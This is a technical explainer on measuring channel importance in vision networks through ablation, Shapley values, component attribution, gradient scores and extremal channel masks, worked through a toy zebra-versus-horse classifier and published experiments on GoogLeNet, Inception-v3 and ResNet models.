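*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that in vision transformers, removing the components its method selected lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random components lowered it by 0.81. Random components are a weak baseline, because many of them may be nearly inactive on the images in question. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses a stronger baseline, neurons chosen by their activation. In its four comparisons, zeroing the neurons its own method chose lowered accuracy by 2.40% to 26.50%. The effect of zeroing the neurons chosen by activation ranged from a gain of 0.16% to a loss of 2.80%, so a strong response was again poor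 evidence that the network used a neuron.

### Where removing one channel misleads

The toy classifier shows that single-channel ablation can mislead in both directions. Its zebra logit is 4 × min(1, c1 + c2) + c3 − 2 × c4, and its horse logit is 6 − 5 × c4. All four channels start at 1, and ablating a channel sets it to 0.

| Removed | Zebra logit | Horse logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | zebra |
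| c1 | 3 | 1 | zebra |
| c2 | 3 | 1 | zebra |
| c3 | 2 | 1 | zebra |
| c4 | 5 | 6 | horse |
| c1 and c2 | −1 | 1 | horse |

Removing either c1 or c2 alone changes neither logit, because the remaining channel makes up for the missing one. Someone who tested the channels one at a time would therefore conclude that both are irrelevant, even though together they supply 4 points of the zebra logit, more than anything else in the layer.

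Greedy removal can miss them too. If the aim is to lower the zebra logit, the best first step is to remove c3, which lowers it by 1 point. After that, removing c1 or c2 alone leaves the logit unchanged, and removing c4 raises it. A search that stops when no single removal lowers the logit would therefore stop before removing both c1 and c2, which would lower it most.

Channel c4, by contrast, is the only channel necessary for the prediction on its own, so a ranking by changed predictions would put it first. But c4 lowers the zebra logit, and the prediction depends on it because it lowers the horse logit by more. Calling c4 evidence for a zebra would be wrong, or at least very odd, because it counts against both classes. Recording both logits avoids this mistake. Melander and colleagues found that outside the toy, in ResNet-50, an active channel can also lower the score of the predicted class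 as well as raise it.

### What a null result permits

If removing a channel doesn't change the output, that shows only that this network doesn't need the channel for these images, with this replacement value and all the other channels intact. The channel may still carry information about the class or contribute to the output of the intact network, and removing several such channels together may change the output.

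Results from small networks suggest that the effect of removing a unit depends on how much spare capacity the network has. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with only 20 units in its first hidden layer to read handwritten digits. Removing one of these units lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, far more than removing any single channel of the AlexNet did, but four of the 20 made little difference when removed. Removing two units together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses. One removal lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, so an average can hide gains as well as losses.

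Morcos and colleagues describe one way redundancy could arise. Dropout during training encourages a network to copy information into several units, but only enough to withstand the fraction of units that dropout removes. Such a network would seem robust if an experimenter removed one unit, but would still fail if they removed all the copies.

However, two channels are not necessarily duplicates when removing both lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the separate drops. Suppose the zebra logit leads by 2 and two unrelated channels each contribute 1.5 to it. Removing either one leaves zebra in front, so accuracy drops only when both are removed. The logits distinguish this case from duplication, because each removal here lowers the zebra logit by 1.5, whereas removing c1 or c2 alone in the toy classifier doesn't lower it at all.

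Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, removed whole blocks, which are much larger than channels, from a current vision network, both separately and together. MambaVision combines attention blocks, like those of a vision transformer, with Mamba blocks, which process image patches as a sequence. In the smallest version, replacing one block's output with its mean lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 points. Replacing all six attention blocks together lowered it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Replacing all six Mamba blocks together lowered it by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum. Nine of the 66 possible pairs did significantly more damage together than separately, and each of the nine consisted of two blocks of the same type.

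They also tested how much of this damage any disturbance of the same size would cause. They took the change that an ablation makes to the network's activations, shuffled it across channels and applied that instead. For single blocks, the shuffled change did nearly as much damage as the real one. The small drops from single ablations therefore reflected the network's sensitivity at that place more than what the block had computed. The test can detect lost content where there is some. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones.

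For the groups, shuffled changes did much less damage than the real ones, even when they reinforced one another across blocks as the real ones do. These shuffled changes caused losses of 7.8 points for the attention blocks and 1.8 for the Mamba blocks, so most of the attention loss and about half of the Mamba loss came from what the blocks had computed. The evidence is weaker for the strongest pairs, because shuffled changes of this kind reproduced most of the extra damage in all but one pair.

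### Compensation by later layers

In the toy classifier, ablating c1 does not change c2. In other networks, a later layer might change its output after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. The best-known evidence comes from language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout is not the only possible cause. The paper also reports that some late layers lower the score of the model's most likely word.

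Those two findings may be connected. Suppose a channel adds 4 to a logit, and a later layer always subtracts half of whatever it receives. Ablating the channel removes both the 4 and the subtraction of 2, so the logit falls by only 2. The later layer seems to have repaired half of the damage, although it applied the same rule before and after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues similarly attribute apparent self-repair in language models to components that were already working against the output before the ablation.

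Either mechanism makes ablation understate a component's direct contribution. The drop still correctly measures the effect of removing that component.

The evidence for vision models is less specific. Kousar and Zia's joint losses show that blocks can compensate for one another, but not whether the remaining blocks changed their output or already carried the same information. Recording the activations of later channels before and after an ablation would help distinguish these cases. Meyes and colleagues showed that VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, could regain most of its lost accuracy within a single round of retraining, even after they had removed up to 80% of the filters in one layer. But retraining changes the weights, so this result doesn't show whether the network could already compensate for the missing filters or only learned to do so during retraining.

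A practical remedy is to test for necessity again after the first removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this in language models by removing the main components and then looking for weak ones that have become important. In the toy classifier, ablating c2 doesn't change the zebra logit at first, but it lowers the logit by 4 points once c1 is gone. It is hard to know which channels to remove first. The 528 channels of inception4d form 139,128 pairs and over 24 million triples, and testing pairs would miss a backup with three copies.

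## Dividing credit among channels that interact

Testing channels one at a time gives c1 and c2 no credit, because the effect of removing either depends on whether the other is intact. Giving each channel a single score requires a rule for combining its effects across different sets of intact channels.

### The Shapley value

The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in game theory in 1953 for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. Here the players are channels, and V(S) is the payoff when the channels in a set S are intact and all the others are ablated (overwritten). We start with every channel ablated and restore them one by one in a random order. A channel's Shapley value is the average change in payoff when it is restored, taken over all possible orders.

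Suppose the payoff is 1 if the toy classifier predicts zebra and 0 otherwise, and zeros replace the ablated channels. While c4 is missing, the horse logit is 6 and the zebra logit is at most 5, so horse wins. Once c4 is back, the horse logit is 1, and zebra wins if c1 or c2 is also present. Channel c4 therefore changes the payoff if it returns after at least one of c1 and c2. This happens in two thirds of the orders, so c4 gets 2/3. Channel c1 changes the payoff only if c4 has already returned and c2 has not. This happens in a sixth of the orders, so c1 gets 1/6, as does c2. Channel c3 never changes the payoff and gets 0.

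For a layer N of n channels, the formula is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain channel i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. For c1, only the sets {c4} and {c3, c4} give a difference of 1. There are three possible sets of size 1 and three of size 2, so c1's value is (1/4) × (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/6, as before.

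The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- Null player: a channel that never changes the payoff, whichever set it joins, gets 0.
- Symmetry: two channels that always have the same effect when added to the same set get equal shares.
- Additivity: if the payoff is the sum of two others, each channel's share is the sum of its shares in those two.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to V(N) − V(∅), the difference between the intact layer and the fully ablated one.

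The table compares the Shapley value with leave-one-out, which is the drop in payoff when one channel is missing and the others are intact.

| Channel | Zebra wins: leave-one-out | Zebra wins: Shapley | Zebra logit: leave-one-out | Zebra logit: Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 2 |
| c2 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 2 |
| c3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c4 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

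Leave-one-out gives c4 all the credit for the prediction. When leave-one-out is applied to the logit, the channels' scores add up to −1, although the logit is 3 points higher with the layer intact than with it ablated.

The choice of payoff matters as much as the choice of rule. Channel c3 adds a point to the zebra logit but never decides the prediction. Channel c4 lowers the zebra logit but gets most of the credit for the zebra prediction, because it lowers the horse logit more. Its shares of the zebra and horse logits are −2 and −5, so by additivity its share of zebra's lead over horse is −2 − (−5) = 3.

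A drawback of symmetry is that duplicate channels divide their credit. If the toy classifier had three interchangeable copies of c1 instead of two, each would get 1/12 of the credit for the prediction, and c4 would get 3/4. A feature with many copies may therefore rank low in a list of single channels even if the classifier needs it.

### Neuron Shapley

Four channels form 16 sets, few enough to check by hand. Inception-v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, has 17,216 filters, too many for any computer to run the network on every possible set. Ghorbani and Zou's method, Neuron Shapley, therefore estimates the filters' Shapley values using three shortcuts.

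The method samples random orders of the filters instead of using every possible order. For each order, it starts from the full network, fixes the filters one by one at their mean outputs, and records each change in accuracy on a batch of 128 images.

The method also stops early when accuracy falls below a threshold (the paper gives both 10% and 20% for Inception-v3) and counts the effect of every remaining filter in that order as zero. This made the computation about ten times faster.

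The last reduction in sampling comes from a multi-armed bandit, a procedure for deciding which uncertain option to sample next. The aim was to find the 100 most valuable filters, which doesn't require measuring every filter precisely. The bandit keeps an upper and a lower bound on each filter's value and samples only the filters whose bounds contain the current 100th-largest value. It stops when none remain. On a smaller network, SqueezeNet, it needed 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling required, and the two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988. For Inception-v3, the whole computation still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

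Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Most filters had values close to zero, and removing 20 random ones made no difference. Comparison with conductance, a gradient score explained below, is a harder test than comparison with random removal. Ghorbani and Zou had to remove 30 filters to reduce accuracy to chance when they chose them by Shapley value, and about twice as many when they chose them by conductance.

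Many of the top 100 filters were in early layers and responded to simple things such as white areas or vertical stripes. Everything later in the network depends on these layers, so a filter there can have a high value without being evidence for any particular class. To find class-specific filters, Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on one class as the payoff and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 for a class sharply reduced the network's ability to recognise it but left overall accuracy intact. For carousels, removing the top 20 left 8% accuracy, while removing the top 20 by conductance left 40%. One of the filters for dumbbells responded to people with visible arms, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often include them.

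### Averaging over broken networks

One objection to Shapley values is that most of the networks they compare hardly function. The formula gives each set size equal weight, and Ghorbani and Zou found that randomly removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters was enough to break it. Roughly nine tenths of the comparisons in each order therefore involve a network that can no longer classify anything, and its behaviour may have little to do with the intact network's.

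These comparisons do little harm if the payoff is accuracy, because a broken network's accuracy can't fall much further. Removing another filter barely changes it, and early stopping sets the change to exactly zero. Each filter's score is then roughly a tenth of its average effect in networks that have lost fewer than 10% of their filters. This factor is the same for every filter, so the ranking reflects the filters' effects in lightly damaged networks. However, the shares no longer add up to the full accuracy, because the last 10 or 20 points aren't credited to any filter.

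This reply doesn't work for logits, which have no lower limit. If each of the other channels is missing with probability q, removing c1 lowers the zebra logit by 4q on average, because the logit falls by 4 when c2 is missing and by 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out is this average at q = 0. The Shapley value is the mean over all q from 0 to 1, which is 2, and three quarters of it comes from values of q above one half. In a real network, the Shapley value would therefore depend mostly on tensors with many channels removed, which are the least like normal ones.

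Some damage is unavoidable, however, because we can't see what c1 can do while c2 is intact. But we can choose how much damage to allow. Rankings based on lightly damaged networks have at least passed one practical test. In the class experiments, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values harmed a nearly intact network more than removing those with the highest leave-one-out scores.

### Predicting the effect of random ablations

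Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fixed the amount of damage in advance. They call their task component attribution, and their method for it COAR. For a single image, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random 5% of the network's filters and ablate them together.
2. Run the image and record the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.
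3. Repeat this many times with new random sets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from the list of intact filters.

The linear model has the form

predicted margin = b + sum of wᵢ over all intact filters i

The weight wᵢ, the filter's estimated contribution, approximates the filter's average effect when 5% of the others are also missing. For the zebra logit of the toy classifier, c1 would get about 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, compared with 0 from leave-one-out and 2 from the Shapley value. The method therefore gives duplicates only a little credit.

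Unlike a Shapley value, such a model makes testable predictions. Shah and colleagues fitted one to a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, using 100,000 random ablations, then compared its predictions with the effects of new random ablations. The average correlation was 0.65. Adding up leave-one-out effects gave 0.34, the best result among the four alternatives they tested. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.74 when they ablated 10% of the filters at a time, and 0.68 when they ablated 15% without refitting the model.

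A correlation of 0.65 means a linear model accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in the margin. The rest includes interactions that no sum of separate contributions can represent, such as the one between c1 and c2. Shah and colleagues suggest that non-linear models might do better. They ablated filters by setting their weights to zero, so batch normalisation may have given some of them a constant non-zero output.

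### Repairing a model by removing channels

Once we know how much a channel contributes to a fault, we can try to correct the fault by ablating the channel, without retraining. Ghorbani and Zou did this with a SqueezeNet that classified faces as male or female. Before ablation, it was 98.0% accurate on CelebA, the celebrity photographs it was trained on, but only 54.7% accurate on black women in PPB, a set that represents black and white women and men equally.

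"Neuron Shapley" used accuracy on half of PPB as the payoff, removed the filters with the most negative Shapley values, and tested the modified model on the other half. Accuracy on black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on CelebA fell slightly. Removing filters chosen by conductance raised the average only to 88.7%, and it took 105 filters, many more than Neuron Shapley needed. Since both halves came from the same collection of portraits, the test doesn't show how well the repaired model would do on other photographs.

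In a second repair, Ghorbani and Zou looked for the filters that an attacker exploits when adding small, invisible changes to an image to cause a chosen misclassification. Removing 16 filters from Inception-v3 reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7 points. This repair was less durable than the first, because an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack on the modified network.

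Shah and colleagues used their weights for a wider range of edits. They computed the weights on a few target images and a few reference images, then ablated the components whose contributions differed most between the two groups.

| Aim | Components ablated | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Make a ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | 66% to 20% on that class |
| Improve the worst group in Waterbirds, a set of birds on misleading backgrounds | 210 | 64% to 83% on that group |
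| Improve the worst group in CelebA | 26 | 47% to 85% on that group |
| Disable a planted trigger, a blue square that makes a ResNet-18 predict "airplane" | 25 | 37% to 84% on images with the square |
| Stop written words from misleading CLIP, a model that matches images with text | 300 | 51% to 89% on images with added words |

The side effects were mostly small, though the CelebA edit reduced accuracy on the whole test set by 5%. Shah and colleagues could also correct any single mistake of the ResNet-50 on ImageNet's validation images with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy. In one case, ablating three filters changed the prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". This is good evidence that the weights can be used to find filters that can change an output, but weaker evidence that those three filters caused the error, because the experimenters knew the right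 answer and searched for ablations that would produce it.

Removing a channel can also harm the recognition of classes that use it legitimately. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found that a VGG-16 used a watermark to recognise safes, because many training photographs of safes had one. A filter that responded to the watermark's thin white letters also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers and spiders' webs by their threads. The researchers concluded that pruning the filter might harm the recognition of pumas and spiders' webs, and that a correction for safes alone might be better.

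### Estimating ablation effects from gradients

Leave-one-out takes one run per channel, and component attribution takes tens of thousands of runs. Gradients are much cheaper. The gradient of a logit z with respect to an activation a is the rate at which z changes when a changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network yields this rate for every activation. If z were linear in the activations, replacing a with r would lower it by exactly (a − r) × ∂z/∂a. With zeros as replacement values, the estimated effect of ablating channel k is therefore

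estimated drop in z = sum over positions of a × ∂z/∂a

This score is known as gradient times activation. For c3 and c4 in the toy classifier, it gives the exact drops of 1 and −2.

The estimate is too small under saturation, when the output is flat near the actual activation but would fall if the activation were much lower. Suppose the output is min(y, 1) and y is 2. Setting y to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated drop is zero. Partial saturation also causes errors. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the function 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its gradient at 1 is only 0.034. The estimate can also be too large. If the output is max(y − 1, 0) and y is 1.1, ablating y lowers the output by 0.1, but the gradient times the activation is 1.1.

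In the toy classifier, c1 and c2 both score zero because a small change to either has no effect on min(1, c1 + c2). Like single-channel ablation, the score does not reflect what the two channels contribute together.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, dealt with saturation by taking gradients at many points instead of one. Their score, conductance, follows a straight path from a baseline image x′, such as a black one, to the actual image x. For a unit y and a network output F, it is

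conductance of y = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

The sum runs over the pixels, and the gradients are evaluated at the image x′ + α(x − x′). A channel's conductance is the sum of the conductances at its positions.

The formula takes less computation than it appears to. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that it is equivalent to integrating gradients at the hidden layer itself. The sum over pixels of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂y/∂xᵢ is the rate at which y changes along the path, so one can move along the path in small steps, multiply each change in y by the current gradient ∂F/∂y, and add up the products.

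Like Shapley values, the conductances of a layer add up to a fixed total, which is F(x) − F(x′). If the four toy channels all rise steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, the gradient for c1 is 4 until c1 and c2 reach one half, and 0 after that. Channel c1 therefore gets 2, and the four scores are 2, 2, 1 and −2, the same as the Shapley values for the zebra logit. The match depends on the duplicates rising together. If c1 reached 1 before c2 began to rise, c1 would get all 4 points.

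*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) defines a simpler measure, internal influence, as a unit's gradient averaged over a chosen distribution of images, such as all images of one class. It measures how sensitive the output is to the unit, but not how much the unit's activation contributes. For example, if the output equals the unit's activation and that activation is −1, the influence is +1 even though the unit lowers the output. Nevertheless, when Leino and colleagues zeroed the units of a fully connected layer of VGG-16 in order of influence, the predicted class's score fell steeply. Using the average influence for the class worked almost as well as computing it separately for each image.

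Concept relevance propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, starts from a class score and divides it backwards through the layers. A unit j in one layer receives a contribution zᵢⱼ = aᵢ × wᵢⱼ from each unit i in the layer before, and these contributions add up to zⱼ. If j has relevance Rⱼ, it passes to i the share

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Summing the shares over all j, and then over all positions in a channel, gives the channel's relevance. The method can also restrict the backward flow to one channel to map which pixels matter through it.

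In a ReLU network, this basic rule gives the same result as gradient times activation. Every active unit has aⱼ = zⱼ, so the division by zⱼ cancels, and only the weights along active paths remain. The rule therefore also fails under saturation. Practical versions often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. The constant absorbs some of the relevance, so relevance is only approximately conserved from layer to layer (*Bridging Human and Model Attention*, 2026).

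Achtibat and colleagues tested their scores for the safe by ablation, zeroing the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark one after another. The filters had supported the prediction but weren't decisive, so the network evidently also used other evidence that the object was a safe.

### How the estimates compare with real ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores with the measured effects of ablating filters in GoogLeNet. For each of 100 images, they ablated the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and correlated the scores with the drops in the top logit.

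| Score | Correlation with the drop |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 |

The test favours gradient times activation, which makes its lead less impressive. As Dhamdhere and colleagues point out, ablating one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient in one large step. The correlations are also hard to compare because each score was tested on its own ten filters.

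Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters together was enough to change an image's predicted class, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten removals. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five images.

Shah and colleagues got much less favourable results for conductance, which, like internal influence, correlated poorly with the effects of their random ablations in all three networks they tested. The two findings are compatible because the tests differ in nearly every respect. The 2018 test compared the damage from removing each of a few strong filters alone, while the 2024 test measured how the margin changes when over a thousand filters, most of them with small effects, are removed at once. A score may therefore rank the main channels for one image well and still be useless for predicting the effect of large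 ablations.

More recent comparisons mostly concern other kinds of model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that in language models, gradient estimates matched the direction of real single ablations far more often than probe estimates did. But *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that in a robot-control model, gradient estimates did not correlate significantly with the measured effects of replacing activations (r = 0.089), and fell further short of those effects in later layers.

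In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured these errors in language models of up to 9 billion parameters. They replaced activations with values from another input and compared the real effects with gradient estimates. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of real effects, depending on the model and the task. One component ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by its gradient estimate.

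If δ is the change to the activations and H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives, the main part of the error is

error ≈ ½ × δᵀHδ

This term measures how much the output curves in the direction of the change. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature came mainly from the rest of the network rather than the component itself. Adding the term to the estimate usually reduced the error. On one GPT-2 task, it cut the error from 18% to 12%, and applying the correction in five smaller steps cut it to 3%. On one task for another model, however, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the change in activations was too large for the approximation. They also used the term to flag the gradient estimate as unreliable when the term was large compared with it.

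This correction assumes a smooth network, so it would not carry over to GoogLeNet. After inception4d, GoogLeNet has only weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling, so its logits are piecewise linear and their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The correction would vanish and every estimate would appear reliable, even where a ReLU switches off partway through an ablation. Taking gradients at several points between the channel's original and replacement values would reveal the switch. But for a single channel, running the network once with the channel ablated takes less computation and gives the exact effect, so gradient scores are most useful for deciding which channels to ablate.

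## The smallest set of channels that keeps the class score

Even an accurate score for every channel doesn't show how many channels a class score needs, or whether the top-ranked ones could support it together. Fong and colleagues therefore looked, for a single image, for the fewest channels of a layer that keep the class logit at its original level when all the others are set to zero. The result is an extremal channel mask, a list with one number from 0 to 1 per channel. Each number multiplies its channel's activations at every position.

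### Searching at a fixed size

One way to find a small set is to maximise the class logit minus a penalty for each channel kept. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi used this kind of objective for pixels in 2017. But nothing about the network determines how large the penalty should be, and the choice can change the result. In the toy classifier, the best set is c1 and c3 if the penalty is half a logit point per channel, but c1 alone if it is two points.

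Fong and colleagues fixed the number of channels instead. For a chosen number a, they looked for

mₐ = the mask m that maximises Φₗ₊(m ⊗ Φₗ(x)) − λ × Rₐ(m)

Here ⊗ applies the mask to the activation tensor Φₗ(x), and Φₗ₊, the rest of the network, returns the class logit. Rₐ(m) is a penalty that is zero only if the mask keeps exactly a channels and removes the rest. Its weight λ also sets a trade-off between class score and mask size, but it is large enough to enforce the size almost exactly, so its exact value should matter little.

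They repeated the search for a range of sizes and chose the smallest one that reached a set level Φ₀:

a* = the smallest a for which Φₗ₊(mₐ ⊗ Φₗ(x)) ≥ Φ₀

The level can be any fraction of the original logit. In the channel experiments, it was the full original logit.

### The penalty on the sorted mask

Gradient methods change a mask in small steps, so the search has to allow values between 0 and 1. The finished mask should contain only ones and zeros, because "25 channels" would mean little if hundreds of others remained at a tenth of their strength. Fixing the sum of the mask values doesn't ensure this. For example, the mask (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) sums to 1 but keeps two of the toy classifier's channels at half strength.

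The penalty therefore sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a target. For a layer of K channels, the target rₐ consists of K − a zeros followed by a ones:

Rₐ(m) = ‖sort(m) − rₐ‖²

The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences. For the mask (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.1) with one channel allowed, sorting gives (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9), and the target is (0, 0, 0, 1). The squared differences are 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01, so the penalty is 0.06. The half-strength mask above gets a much larger penalty of 0.5.

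Sorting changes only the order of the values, so a program can pass the gradient of each sorted value back to the channel it came from. In the example, the penalty pushes 0.9 up towards 1 and pushes 0.2 and 0.1 down towards 0. This reinforces the current ranking, so a channel that ranks low when the penalty becomes strong is unlikely to move back up.

### The experiment on GoogLeNet

Fong and colleagues applied the method to the 528 channels of inception4d. They tested 21 sizes: 1, 5, 10, 20, 25, 35, 40, every multiple of 10 from 50 to 100, every multiple of 50 from 150 to 450, and 528. For each size, they ran 300 optimisation steps with a learning rate of 0.01. The weight λ rose steadily from 0 to 1,500 over the first 150 steps and then stayed there, so the optimisation could raise the logit fairly freely before settling on a set of channels. Each image took 6,300 steps.

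For a photograph of a Leonberg, a large breed of dog, 25 channels, less than 5% of the layer's channels, were enough to reach the original logit. Images labelled Ibizan hound and dowitcher needed 10 channels each, a kite needed 25 and a bighorn sheep 35. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi give further counts, which vary widely, in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*. The table groups 40 of them.

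| Channels kept | Number of images | Class names given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | banana, honeycomb, golden retriever |
| 5 or 10 | 11 | paddle, goldfinch, steel drum |
| 20 to 50 | 8 | junco, malamute, megalith |
| 80 to 100 | 4 | skunk, stingray, matchstick, fireboat |

The median is 10 channels. Counts can also differ within a class. For example, one image labelled "abaya" needed 10 channels and another needed 25.

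A small set can reach the original logit partly because ablation also removes channels that lower the logit. In the toy classifier, the highest zebra logit is 4 with one channel, 5 with two or three, and only 3 with all four. The best set of each smaller size gives a higher logit than the intact layer because it leaves out c4. In Fong and colleagues' Leonberg example, 25 channels already reach the original logit, which is the logit with all 528 channels. The logit therefore can't keep increasing over the whole range, although they describe it as increasing monotonically with the number of channels.

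### When one channel seems to be enough

A count of one may overstate how much the layer contributes. The search tried no set smaller than one channel, so it could not detect when a class needed none. In the toy classifier, the horse logit is 1 on the intact layer and 6 when every channel is set to zero. Keeping only c1 also gives 6, so the method would report one channel for "horse", although c1 has no effect on that logit. The same can happen in a real network for any class with a low logit on the image.

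The class names in the supplement's channel figures don't seem to match the pictures. According to the captions, the pictures are ImageNet validation images 1 to 42 and include snakes, a crib, porcupines and a baseball player. But the names printed beside them include chain mail, skunk, honeycomb and banana. Another figure in the same supplement labels the first validation images as sea snake, alp and Shetland sheepdog.

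If only the printed names are wrong, the counts still hold. But if the search used the logits of the printed classes, the count for "banana" is the number of channels needed to match the banana logit on a picture of something else. One channel, or even none, might easily be enough for that. Fong and colleagues don't report anything that would show which explanation is right, so the 17 single-channel results are weak evidence that one channel can support a correct classification.

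### Preservation, deletion and the hybrid

The search keeps a set of channels and ablates the rest, so a success shows that the set is sufficient for the logit. In their abstract, Fong and colleagues call these channels "necessary for classification", but the search doesn't show this, because the network might do just as well without them.

They also define two other objectives, which come from earlier work on pixels. Preservation, the objective used so far, maximises the logit when only the chosen set remains. Deletion looks for a set whose removal lowers the logit as far as possible. The hybrid maximises the difference between the logit with only the set kept and the logit with only the set removed. In the toy classifier, the three objectives choose different channels:

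| Objective | Best single channel | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation: highest logit with only the set kept | c1 or c2 (4) | c1 and c3, or c2 and c3 (5) |
| Deletion: lowest logit with only the set removed | c3 (2) | c1 and c2 (−1) |
| Hybrid: first logit minus the second | c1 or c2 (4 − 3 = 1) | c1 and c2 (4 + 1 = 5) |

The preservation and deletion sets differ in large part because c1 and c2 are duplicates. Keeping one copy is enough to preserve the logit, so the preservation set contains one copy and c3. Lowering the logit by more than a point requires removing both copies, so the deletion set contains c1 and c2. Removing channels one at a time missed these duplicates, but a deletion search can find them if it compares pairs of channels.

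Even deleting the chosen channels doesn't show that each one is necessary. For c1 and c2, it shows only that the network needs at least one of them.

All the channel experiments used preservation. To support the word "necessary", Fong and colleagues would have had to zero the 25 Leonberg channels, keep the other 503, and show that the Leonberg logit fell, but they don't report this test.

### A kept logit is not a kept decision

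The method follows one logit and ignores the other 999. Keeping the class logit therefore doesn't guarantee that the network still predicts the class. The toy classifier shows how the two can separate:

| Channels kept | Zebra logit | Horse logit | Zebra logit at least 3? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 | 1 | yes | zebra |
| c1 | 4 | 6 | yes | horse |
| c1 and c3 | 5 | 6 | yes | horse |
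| c1 and c4 | 2 | 1 | no | zebra |
| c2 and c4 | 2 | 1 | no | zebra |
| c1, c3 and c4 | 3 | 1 | yes | zebra |

Keeping only c1 raises the zebra logit from 3 to 4, so this mask satisfies the rule with the smallest possible set. But it also raises the horse logit to 6, which changes the prediction to horse. Preserving the zebra prediction requires keeping c4 and one of the duplicates, although the zebra logit then falls below 3.

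One can easily check whether this happened in GoogLeNet by looking at all 1,000 logits for the masked tensor, but Fong and colleagues don't report the predicted class for their channel masks.

TorchRay, the software library they released with the paper, includes a different objective that would reduce the problem, called the "contrastive reward". Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* defines it as the chosen class's logit minus the highest other logit, which is the margin that Shah and colleagues used. On the zebra image the original margin is 2. The best single channel gives −2 and the best pair gives 1, so the smallest sets that restore the full margin have three channels: c3, c4 and either duplicate. But the released function produces masks over image positions, so an experimenter would have to adapt it to produce one number per channel.

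### How small and how unique

The table also shows that there can be more than one smallest set. No single channel preserves the zebra prediction, but keeping c1 and c4 does, and so does keeping c2 and c4. Someone who found only one of these pairs might wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use the duplicate channel in the other pair.

Fong and colleagues write that any mask smaller than the extremal one gives a logit below the set level, so a single mask describes a whole family of perturbations. The claim holds only if the search tests every size and finds the best mask at each.

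The channel search meets neither condition. It tested 20 channels and then 25, so "25 channels" means that it found a working mask with 25 channels but not with 20. A set of 21 might have been enough. Likewise, the largest count in the supplement, 100, means that the search failed at 90.

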